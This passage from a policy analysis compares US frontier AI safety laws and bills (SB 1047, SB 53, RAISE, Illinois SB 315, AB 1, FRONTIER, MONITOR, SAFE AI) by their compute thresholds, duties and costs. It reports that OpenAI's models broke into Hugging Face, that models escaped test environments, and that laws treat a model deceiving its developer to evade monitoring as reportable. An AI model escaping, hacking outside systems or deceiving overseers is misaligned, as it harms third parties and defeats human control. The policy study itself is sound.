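Opponents had predicted some of these problems. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California Bill SB 1047* argued that the cost of a training run is often hard to state, and that regulators would have a reason to examine companies' accounts. It added that falling compute prices would favour latecomers, who could train an equally large model for less than $100 million and escape the rules that bound the first company. *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, a supporter's post on the forum LessWrong, conceded that the cost test made the boundary slightly harder to find, but rejected the idea that a company spending $100 million on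 compute could call itself small. Both points are valid, since the test protected small companies by making coverage depend on a price that can change by a third within months.

### Fine-tuned models

SB 1047 set separate thresholds for companies that adapt someone else's model. A company that fine-tuned a covered model would have become responsible for the result if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. Otherwise, it would have had no duties as a developer. Unlike the EU's one-third rule, these thresholds did not vary with the size of the original model.

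Wiener added the $10 million test in August 2024. Calvin, who worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's three sponsors, presents it in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* as a permanent protection for open-source developers, because no agency could lower it. At first the test would have made almost no difference, because 3 × 10^25 operations cost about $57 million at October 2026 prices, so any company above the compute threshold would also have exceeded $10 million. The test would have mattered only if the state had later cut the compute threshold sharply.

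SB 1047 was meant to keep the original developer responsible for lightly modified copies of a covered model, which it called "covered model derivatives". But the final text counted fine-tuned copies as derivatives only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Under a literal reading, a copy retrained for $50,000 to remove its safeguards was neither a covered model nor a covered model derivative. This looks like a drafting error, since the bill elsewhere required developers to guard against unsafe modifications.

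### Duties beyond reporting

The executive order asked what companies were doing. SB 1047 would have told them what to do, starting before training.

| Stage | Duty under SB 1047 |
|---|---|
| Before training | Protect the model against theft and misuse; build the ability to shut it down fully; adopt and publish a safety protocol |
| Before use or release | Test whether the model could cause "critical harm"; keep records that let outsiders repeat the tests; put safeguards in place |
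| Release decision | Do not use or release the model if it poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm |
| Every year | Hire an outside auditor; send the attorney general a signed statement of compliance |
| After an incident | Report to the attorney general within 72 hours |

SB 1047 defined critical harm as mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage from certain cyberattacks or crimes committed by a model, or similarly serious harm. The shutdown duty applied only to copies the developer controlled, which excluded copies of open-weight models that others had downloaded. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who rented enough compute to train a covered model, ask how they intended to use it, and be able to shut down the machines those customers were renting.

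The assembly committee called these requirements "not onerous", partly because the large developers claimed they already did most of the risk assessment voluntarily. If they did, the added cost would have come mostly from the audits, the legal work and the risk of penalties. The attorney general could have sought up to 10% of the market cost of the training compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones, or up to $19 million and $57 million for a $190 million run. After the August amendments, these penalties would have applied only if a violation had caused harm or created an imminent threat to public safety. The same amendments removed a planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division, which would have charged developers fees to cover its costs.

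A release ban imposes a cost separate from any penalties. A developer that found an unreasonable risk after training would have had to hold back a model trained on at least $100 million of compute until it could reduce the risk. Nobody could predict how often that would happen.

### The veto and the sponsors' answer

Gavin Newsom, California's governor, vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected to choosing models by their cost and compute. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove "equally or even more dangerous", so a law limited to the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, regardless of whether the model made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He accepted that California might have to act alone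 and should not wait for a catastrophe, but wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do.

The objection about small models concerned a gap in the bill that Wiener had widened by adding the cost test. The early clause on performance could have covered an efficient model trained with less compute, and the executive order's lower threshold would have covered many specialised biological models. The final bill included neither. The state could have lowered the compute threshold from 2027, but the $100 million minimum would still have excluded smaller models. Closing the gap in a later version would have revived the startups' complaint.

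The objection about use is weaker against this bill because its sponsors were worried about rare disasters, and a model that helps someone make a weapon is dangerous wherever it runs. Ari Kagan of Economic Security Project Action, whose California branch co-sponsored the bill, argued at the town hall meeting that such uses were already illegal and that banning them would not stop a terrorist group.

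In a statement from his office, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener said that companies' voluntary promises were unenforceable and that the veto left them with no binding restrictions from US policymakers. He called it "patently absurd" to suggest that the bill lacked an empirical basis, and complained that the governor's office had not raised its criticisms while the bill could still be amended. He did not address the point about small models. Calvin called the veto a gamble with public safety. The statement also quoted the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who had described the bill as a sensible approach.

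### What survived

Wiener introduced SB 53 in 2025, and it became law with the same threshold of 10^26 operations. It replaced the training-cost test with one based on the developer's annual revenue, which a regulator can find in ordinary accounts and which doesn't change with the price of a chip-hour. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that, unlike SB 1047, the new bill did not require developers to be able to shut a model down. SB 53 kept the protection for whistleblowers and CalCompute, a plan for a public computing cluster. The maximum penalty fell to $1 million per violation, according to a later analysis for the California Legislature. Under SB 1047, the developer of even the cheapest covered model could have faced a first penalty of up to $10 million.

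## California's SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws

SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large AI developers to publish how they manage severe risks and to follow what they publish. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. All three laws let developers choose their own tests and safeguards, so most of the work they require is writing and reporting.

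### A compute test and a revenue test

SB 53, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes by the developer. The statute does not address synthetic data, distillation or failed runs, so developers must decide for themselves several questions that the European Commission answers in its annex.

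A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training a model on which it intends to use that much compute. The definition refers to compute the company itself uses, so a firm that lightly retrains someone else's model seems to fall outside it. The EU rules and SB 1047 both set separate thresholds for such firms.

Most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers", which are those with gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting the companies that control them and those they control. Suppose a startup with revenue of $300 million in 2025 begins a training run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP in March 2026. It is a frontier developer but not a large one. If its revenue reaches $520 million in 2026, it becomes large on 1 January 2027, even though its model is the same. If a corporation with $100 billion in sales bought control of the startup, the startup would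 become large at once because their revenues would be added together.

A company's revenue is a poor indicator of how dangerous its models are and an imperfect indicator of what it can afford. For example, a laboratory that has raised billions from investors but sells nothing stays in the lower tier.

The compute test is harder for outsiders to check because SB 53 doesn't require developers to tell the state when a model crosses 10^26 FLOP, or to publish how much compute they used in training. This matters in practice, since Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP.

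California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to both tests every year, starting by 1 January 2027. It has to consider whether a developer can tell in advance that the law will apply, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. The legislature would have to pass any changes.

### What each tier must do

| Subject | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
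| Safety framework | No duty | Publish one, follow it and review it every year |
| Transparency report for each new model | Contact details, release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions | Also summarise the risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Same |
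| Risks from internal use | No duty | Send summaries to the state, normally every three months |
| Whistleblowers | Do not silence or punish covered employees; tell them their rights | Also run an anonymous reporting channel |
| Maximum civil penalty | None | $1 million per violation |

The safety framework must explain how the developer handles "catastrophic risk". SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

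The framework required by SB 53 must cover ten topics, including the capability levels that would make a model dangerous, the safeguards for models that reach those levels, the security of the parameters and the risks of using models inside the company. The developer must describe its approach to each topic. For example, it must explain how it uses outside evaluators, but the law doesn't specify how many it should hire or what they should test.

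A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined, which turns earlier promises into legal duties. It may weaken the framework if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. Companies therefore have a reason to promise less, because a detailed framework creates more ways to break the law than a vague one. Public criticism is the main pressure against doing so.

The summaries of internal risk go to California's Office of Emergency Services and stay confidential. They cover the period when staff are already using a powerful model that customers can't yet buy, which a law that applied only at release would not cover. A developer may replace the three-month schedule with another reasonable one by informing the office in writing.

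Four kinds of event count as a "critical safety incident" that developers must report:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's parameters, changes them or steals them, and a person is killed or injured as a result
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and a person is killed or injured
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

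The whistleblower rules protect "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. They may report dangers to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. If an employee shows in court that reporting a danger contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticised late amendments that narrowed who qualifies. An engineer outside the safety team who notices a problem is probably not a covered employee, although an older California law still protects workers who report legal violations.

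Only the attorney general can seek the civil penalties, and only from large developers. A smaller frontier developer that never publishes a transparency report therefore breaks the law but can't be fined under it. The maximum fine of $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold. The EU's maximum for a company of that size is at least €15 million.

### New York and Illinois

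New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, on condition that the legislature amend it. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the original act differed markedly from SB 53 in its definitions, duties and penalties, and the amendment signed in March 2026 aligned the two. Some differences remain, including SB 53's whistleblower protection. New York also has its Department of Financial Services oversee developers, according to Intelligibberish's *AI Regulation Tracker* (2026).

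Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315). *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) highlights an added requirement that large developers hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. The table uses the amended New York law.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
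| Trigger for the main duties | 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | Same | Same |
| Main duties | Framework, transparency reports, incident reports, summaries of internal risk | Similar, with a state oversight office | Similar, with a yearly independent audit |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
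| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |

The overlap keeps costs down because a developer can adapt one framework for all three states. Developers will probably also organise their incident reporting around the shortest deadline, so California's 15-day deadline will matter less from 2027. Illinois lawmakers estimated that the three states make up about 40% of the US AI market, according to Dougherty (2026), and few developers would build a separate product for the rest. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), calls the result essentially a national framework. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. The accounting firm KPMG warns that the Trump administration may challenge some of these state laws.

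The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three laws, argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than lawmakers can write detailed rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must depend on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The Illinois audit partly addresses this problem because an auditor can establish whether a company ran the tests it promised. However, a company that promised weak tests can pass the audit and still know little about its model.

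### The first year in California

By summer 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all issued or expanded their safety frameworks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The institute, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation, complained that the frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and a clear statement of who makes the decisions. A framework with these weaknesses could still comply with SB 53, which requires developers to address thresholds and outside assessment but doesn't require the thresholds to be numerical or the assessors to be independent.

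Publication lets outsiders compare a company's promises with its reports. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including one on loss of control, but had not done so for its Astra models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). If the group is right, OpenAI could have breached both its duty to follow its framework and its duty to summarise risk assessments at release. Researchers can also compare successive versions of a framework, and *Silent Revision* (2026) measures developers' undisclosed changes.

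An outsider can spot a missing document this way but can't tell whether a published test result is accurate. The summaries of internal risk and the incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services won't start publishing anonymised totals until January 2027, so the public has had no official count of incidents for most of the first year.

The most serious known incident, the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, may not have been reportable. No deaths or injuries were reported, which rules out the two categories that require them, and the damage was far below $1 billion. That leaves deception of the developer, which counts only if it happened outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increased catastrophic risk. It is arguable whether the incident met those conditions.

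*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) concludes that SB 53 did not apply and reports that Wiener considers this a mistake. But Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's summary of her bill to amend SB 53, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), says it is unclear whether any of the year's incidents met the threshold, and that much of what the public knows about these incidents comes from the companies' voluntary disclosures.

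OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California in August to strengthen it (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed the company over the incidents (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). He sued in November, arguing that poor safeguards had led to the hack (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack*, 2026). A subpoena can obtain records that SB 53 lets the company keep internal, but prosecutors use it after something has gone wrong.

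*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the reasoning behind SB 53. Lawmakers may lock in bad rules if they act early or leave the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence they lack by having companies choose and disclose their own methods and having the state check their claims. The study treats several basic choices as open, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed a framework must be and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency. It also concludes that California needs more capacity to evaluate models and must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

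These gaps are in the "verify" half of the policy. One of the study's writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which must fill some of these gaps, and another has joined Anthropic, which the law regulates.

### What AB 1 would add

In November 2026 Governor Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047 two years earlier, endorsed much stricter rules. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommends that the state set minimum standards, require independent testing throughout a model's development, and be able to order an emergency shutdown. It cites dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside systems.

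Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act, on 7 December 2026. Its main addition is the "embedded evaluator", an outside assessor whom the state would assign to work inside each large developer. SB 53 requires a company only to describe how it uses third parties, and Illinois lets the company hire its own auditor. An auditor who wants next year's contract has an incentive to be lenient, which state assignment would weaken. An evaluator inside the company could also see unreleased models and raw test results, which a yearly auditor might see late or not at all.

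The bill would need enough qualified assessors who don't depend on the companies they assess. Two recent California laws are meant to help. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. In October, lawmakers were still learning about the pitfalls of compulsory audits, according to Johnson (2026), in *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*.

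AB 1 would also change both tests, according to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading by a writer who supports the bill. The compute threshold would fall to 10^25 operations, the same as the EU's. On Kumar and Manning's median forecast, that would roughly triple the number of models above the threshold at the end of 2026. A developer would count as large if it spent more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development, whatever its revenue, so the test would cover well-funded laboratories with no sales.

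At the October 2026 transaction price, $100 million rents enough compute for about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. A company that trained one model of 10^26 FLOP in a year would normally count as large under AB 1, while one whose only large run used just over 10^25 FLOP could stay in the lower tier. Spending would largely determine how developers are classified, as compute does now.

| Subject | SB 53 | AB 1 as introduced |
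|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^25 operations |
| Large developer | Revenue above $500 million | More than $100 million a year on frontier research and development |
| Outside verification | Developer describes its own approach | State assigns evaluators to work inside the company |
| Incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 24 hours, or one hour if lives are at risk |
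| Risk assessment | Large developers follow their own framework | Compulsory before internal use and before release |
| Emergency powers | None | State can order a developer to contain an incident or disclose information |

According to Bauer-Kahan's summary, the bill would expand the definition of a critical incident to include loss-of-control cases like those of summer 2026. It would also strengthen whistleblower protection and, as Mowshowitz reads it, treat AI systems that improve themselves as a source of catastrophic risk. A separate bill, SB 27, would limit how much compute developers may spend on research.

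AB 1's backers include the attorney general, who is a co-sponsor, and the speaker of the state assembly, who is a co-author. Mowshowitz expects it to pass in similar form once legislators fix some technical problems. Congress could still block parts of it. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* mentions a federal draft that would override state laws on model development for three years.

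### Which costs are new

Large developers already did much of what SB 53 requires. The law's findings describe published safety frameworks as an established industry practice, though not every company reported enough. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic wrote that much of its new compliance framework had evolved from the safety policy it had followed since 2023. The company also already published system cards, which describe a model's tests and risks, and SB 53 accepts these as transparency reports. Brookings, a think tank, concluded that much of the law codifies what the major companies already claimed to do.

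The new tasks are mostly administrative. A large developer has to send the state summaries of internal risk, keep staff ready to report incidents, run the anonymous channel and give each whistleblower a monthly update. It must also keep unredacted copies of published documents for five years. Lawyers have more to check, because a misleading statement about the framework can now bring a fine. A company with no earlier framework would have to build the whole system.

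Anthropic's statement gives no cost figures for any of this, and fiscal analyses in the California legislature estimate a bill's cost to the state, not to developers. The closest official figure is the US Commerce Department's estimate for its own quarterly survey, which is 333 hours a year for each developer. If SB 53's quarterly summaries took as long, at an assumed $200 an hour, they would cost a developer with $500 million in annual revenue 0.013% of that revenue. Risk summaries require more judgement than a list of training runs, but even twenty times that amount would be less than 0.3% of revenue.

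The Illinois audit is a new cost for every developer the law covers. At an illustrative price of $1 million, it would equal 0.2% of revenue for a developer with $500 million in revenue and 0.005% for one with $20 billion. These costs are fixed, and none of the three laws directly requires spending that grows with use, such as running a safeguard classifier on every conversation. But a developer that promises such a classifier in its framework must keep paying for it or publicly explain why it stopped.

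AB 1 would cost more. If the developer had to pay five embedded evaluators an assumed $400,000 each, the total would be $2 million a year, or 2% of the research budget of a developer just above the $100 million line. The company's own staff would also spend time answering the evaluators' questions and giving them secure access. The compulsory assessment before internal use could cost even more, because the developer's researchers might have to wait to use a new model. A developer could shorten the wait by testing the model during training.

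## The federal bills of 2026 and the dispute over small developers

The state laws mostly require developers to produce documentation and keep their own commitments. Four federal proposals from the second half of 2026, none of which is law, go further. Each would also let the government stop a dangerous model.

| Proposal | Stage | Main trigger | Main cost to developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | House bill of July 2026, later revised | Training above 10^26 operations, with tiers set by revenue and spending | Staff time and access for assessors |
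| MONITOR Act | Senate bill of December 2026 | Release of an advanced model | Waiting for approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft of December 2026 | Use of a frontier model, inside or outside the company | Legal exposure |
| Anthropic's draft | Circulated privately, leaked in October 2026 | Training above 10^25 operations | Evaluators' fees and staff time |

### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, introduced the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists two more sponsors from each party. According to Policy Gradients, a policy blog that favours the bill, the act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages that drew heavy criticism for overriding state laws.

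The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same compute threshold as California, 10^26 operations, and counts the same stages of training. It sorts developers into three tiers. The dollar amounts for each tier are totals for a company and its affiliates over the previous 36 months, and a company must meet both amounts to enter the tier.

| Tier | Revenue | AI development spending | Duties added at this tier |
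|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Report on each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Above $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire a yearly auditor; summarise internal risks, normally every three months; register and pay a fee |
| Very large | Above $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Submit to continuing assessment by a licensed outside organisation |

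These tests classify companies differently from California's, which uses only annual revenue, with a threshold of $500 million. A company that earned $60 million over three years and spent $1.2 billion on AI would be large under the federal bill but not in California. One with $600 million in yearly sales and $300 million in yearly AI spending would be large only in California. A laboratory with no sales would stay in the lowest federal tier whatever it spent. Spending on security and evaluation counts toward the AI spending total, so a developer just below $1 billion could cross that threshold by testing its models more.

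The yearly auditor checks whether a large developer did what its framework promised. The licensed assessor has the harder job of judging whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. The bill requires a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, so the assessor has to compare, for example, faster drug research with a small chance of a pandemic.

Each assessment would also start a series of deadlines. If a very large developer received a report on 1 March, it would have until 15 March to tell the assessor how it would fix any problems. The assessor would then have a week to judge the plan. By 31 March the company would have to send its response to the Commerce Department and publish a redacted copy of the report. Assessments would take place at least twice a year, and the department could order extra ones after an incident.

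Most of the cost is therefore the time of the assessors and of the employees who answer them. Twenty assessors at an assumed $400,000 each would cost $8 million a year. Over three years that is $24 million, or 0.24% of the $10 billion in development spending that puts a company in the top tier. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, so developers may bear some of this cost even without a law.

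The penalties are much heavier than California's. The maximum for breaking the reporting or assessment rules is $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, so a missing document could cost up to $30 million a month. Unlike California's fines, the reporting penalty applies to every tier.

The bill also drops the requirement that someone be hurt before theft of a model's parameters or loss of control of a model becomes reportable. A case like the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models would be much harder to leave unreported under this wording than under SB 53.

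The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, sale or internal use of a frontier model, but only after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning one that is present or impending and meets the same casualty or damage limits as in SB 53. An order would take effect as soon as the developer received it and would normally extend to fine-tuned versions of the model. This power would cover every developer above 10^26 operations, including those with no revenue.

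Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. The July text would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures. Hashim and colleagues report that the revision leaves stronger state laws in place, as do the other two congressional proposals. They call it the least prescriptive of the three because it sets no binding federal safety standards. A developer could therefore face both an Illinois audit and a federal one in the same year, although one firm might do both.

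### Approval before release

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing system in which a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent verification organisations would do the testing. In September, Schiff had called for "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies and argued that only legislation could bind every company (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026).

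Under licensing, the largest cost is likely to come from delay. For illustration, if a new model would add $5 million a day to its developer's profit, a 30-day review would cost the company $150 million. By comparison, renting the chips for a training run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $190 million. A company could shorten the delay by applying while it was still preparing the launch. Competitors that needed the same approval would also be delayed, so the developer would keep some customers who would otherwise have switched.

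Being refused a license would cost a developer far more than a delay, because it would already have paid for training. Safe models would have to wait as well as dangerous ones. Under the FRONTIER Act's emergency power, a developer can sell a model until the government finds an imminent risk. Licensing protects the public better against dangers that nobody has noticed, but every developer bears the cost with each release.

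According to Hashim and colleagues, the MONITOR Act would in effect write the Trump administration's current practice into law. If so, the bill could add little delay for companies that already wait for the government's agreement.

### Evaluators inside the company, and liability

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and a discussion draft on 2 December. Maloy, of Utah, is the only Republican named on any of the three current congressional texts. In her office's release, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs describes the proposal as a minimum that states may exceed and says it includes civil penalties and a targeted emergency power.

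Under the draft, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Hashim and colleagues consider the draft the strongest of the three proposals. Testing before internal use could delay research as well as sales, because developers now rely on their newest models to write code and run experiments.

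The liability rule would create a different kind of expense, one that rises with use. A developer would be liable for unintended actions that its models take against third parties, such as Hugging Face, which had no part in OpenAI's test. In a hypothetical case, if a company's AI agents carried out 10 billion tasks a year, one task in 100 million harmed an outsider, and the average claim came to $1 million, the company would face 100 claims and pay $100 million, or one cent per task. The real figures are hard to estimate because a single disaster could cost more than all the ordinary claims combined. Insurers would face the same difficulty in setting a premium.

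Liability has an advantage over a fixed list of tests. A developer that makes its agents safer pays less, whichever method it uses, and the regulator doesn't have to know the best method in advance.

The SAFE AI Act would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, require companies to set limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on "inputs to the development of frontier models", which include compute. The centre could also require a given level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this power would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

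They mainly criticize the timetable. The emergency power would start almost at once, but most other measures would start 18 months after the act passed. If Congress passed it in June 2027, those measures would begin in December 2028, by which time developers would probably have replaced today's models several times.

### Anthropic's draft

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed the draft and said it set out policies the company had advocated since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Under the draft, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine each developer and its frontier models. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on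 the results. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing its assessment.

The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's control. The draft would also override some state laws, which would save developers part of the cost of complying with several sets of rules.

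Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is today. But the tests for blocking a model are closer than this suggests, because both the draft and the July FRONTIER bill require an imminent risk and use the same casualty and dollar thresholds. The FRONTIER bill covers more causes, including chemical and nuclear weapons and serious crimes that a model commits without human oversight, and it lets the government halt development as well as release or use. It also requires the largest developers' assessors to hold a licence, which the Commerce Department could revoke for poor work. Registration alone gives the department less control over assessors' quality.

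### What 10^25 operations will cost

Safety advocates found Anthropic's draft too weak, but David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, objected that its compute threshold would eventually cover startups. The draft set the threshold at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in the FRONTIER Act.

The argument depends on the price of computing. At the October 2026 transaction price for H100 chips, 10^25 FLOP cost about $19 million. Epoch AI's 2023 study *Trends in Machine Learning Hardware* found that performance per dollar doubled about every 2.1 years for chips used in machine learning. At that rate, the price of a fixed amount of compute falls by nearly half in two years and by almost three-quarters in four. The table projects the October 2026 price forward at this rate and covers only the chips for one successful run.

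| Training run | October 2026 | October 2028 | October 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP, 16-bit | $19 million | $10 million | $5 million |
| 10^25 FLOP, 8-bit | $9.5 million | $5 million | $2.5 million |
| 10^26 FLOP, 16-bit | $190 million | $98 million | $51 million |

A startup that had raised $100 million would spend 19% of that on a 16-bit run of 10^25 FLOP today, but 5% in 2030. If the whole project, including staff and failed runs, cost five times as much as the final run, the 2030 total would be about $25 million. A well-funded startup could afford that, but it would still be far beyond the budgets of most university laboratories. On these assumptions, Sacks is right about the direction of the change, which would take years rather than months.

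Recent prices have not followed the trend. When Jack Clark estimated in March 2024 that 10^25 FLOP would cost $7 million in 8-bit arithmetic, he assumed $2 per H100-hour. If the cost had then fallen at Epoch AI's rate, it would have been about $3 million by October 2026. The actual cost on an H100 was $9.5 million, because demand had pushed up rental prices. The comparison shows that a shortage can delay the fall in price by several years, but it doesn't refute the long-run trend, because Clark's $2 was a round assumption and newer chips may do the same work more cheaply.

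Many startups adapt an open-weight model that another company trained. Whether they cross the threshold depends more on how a law counts compute than on the price of a chip-hour. If the law counts the compute that went into the original model and has no separate rule for companies that modify it, a startup could cross 10^25 FLOP with a few thousand dollars of fine-tuning. The FRONTIER Act seems to avoid this in the same way as SB 53, though the wording could be clearer.

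### Ways to spare small companies

The simplest reply to Sacks is to add a second test based on money. In support of the FRONTIER Act, the Office of Congressman Obernolte argued that tying coverage to large research investments would let "smaller innovators" build products instead of dealing with red tape. The summary from the Office of Congresswoman Trahan (2026) also describes the higher tiers as based on spending. At today's price, a company would need to complete about 52 training runs of 10^25 FLOP in three years to spend $1 billion on them. At the projected 2030 price, it would need nearly 200. A spending test therefore protects startups better as computing gets cheaper, because the same dollars buy more compute.

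The FRONTIER Act would impose some duties on small companies. In the June draft that preceded it, a company needed more than $50 million in revenue to count as a frontier developer, according to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison with the state laws by the privacy think tank FPF. The July bill applies that revenue test only to the "large" tier. A startup above 10^26 operations but below the revenue threshold would thus have to publish model reports and report incidents, with fines of up to $1 million a day, but would not need an auditor.

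Another reply is to let a regulator raise the threshold as computing becomes cheaper. Under the July bill, a Commerce Department official would review the compute and dollar thresholds at least every two years and could raise any of them with 180 days' notice. To keep the cost of crossing a 10^25 threshold at $19 million, the official would have to raise the threshold to about 1.9 × 10^25 in 2028 and 3.7 × 10^25 in 2030.

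One weakness of the bill is that the official could not lower a threshold. The official must cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, and must take account of better algorithms as well as better hardware. Cheaper hardware is a reason to raise a threshold, because it brings more small companies over a fixed line, while better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because they let a model reach a dangerous capability with less compute. If the effect of better algorithms proved stronger, only Congress could lower the threshold.

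That possibility is also the main argument for covering some small companies. A cyberattack that causes $1 billion in damage is equally harmful whether the model's developer has 50 employees or 5,000. A small company may also have weaker security, since guarding a model's parameters costs roughly the same regardless of revenue. If algorithms keep improving, a $5 million training run in 2030 could produce a model as capable as one that only the largest companies can afford today. The threshold would then cover startups because their models had become powerful, which is what its supporters want.

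Defenders of startups can reply that larger companies will already be selling more capable models by 2030, so one more model at today's level would add little danger. This argument is persuasive if the startup's safeguards are about as good as its competitors' and society has adapted to models of that strength by then. It is less persuasive for an open-weight release, because the developer can't withdraw copies people have downloaded.

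Sacks's objection is therefore strongest against a law that gives every developer above 10^25 operations the same duties. It is much weaker if small companies only have to report incidents and run basic tests, while only companies that spend heavily must have audits and resident evaluators. California's AB 1 comes close to this arrangement because it has a separate test for research spending.

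## California's SB 27 and limits on research compute

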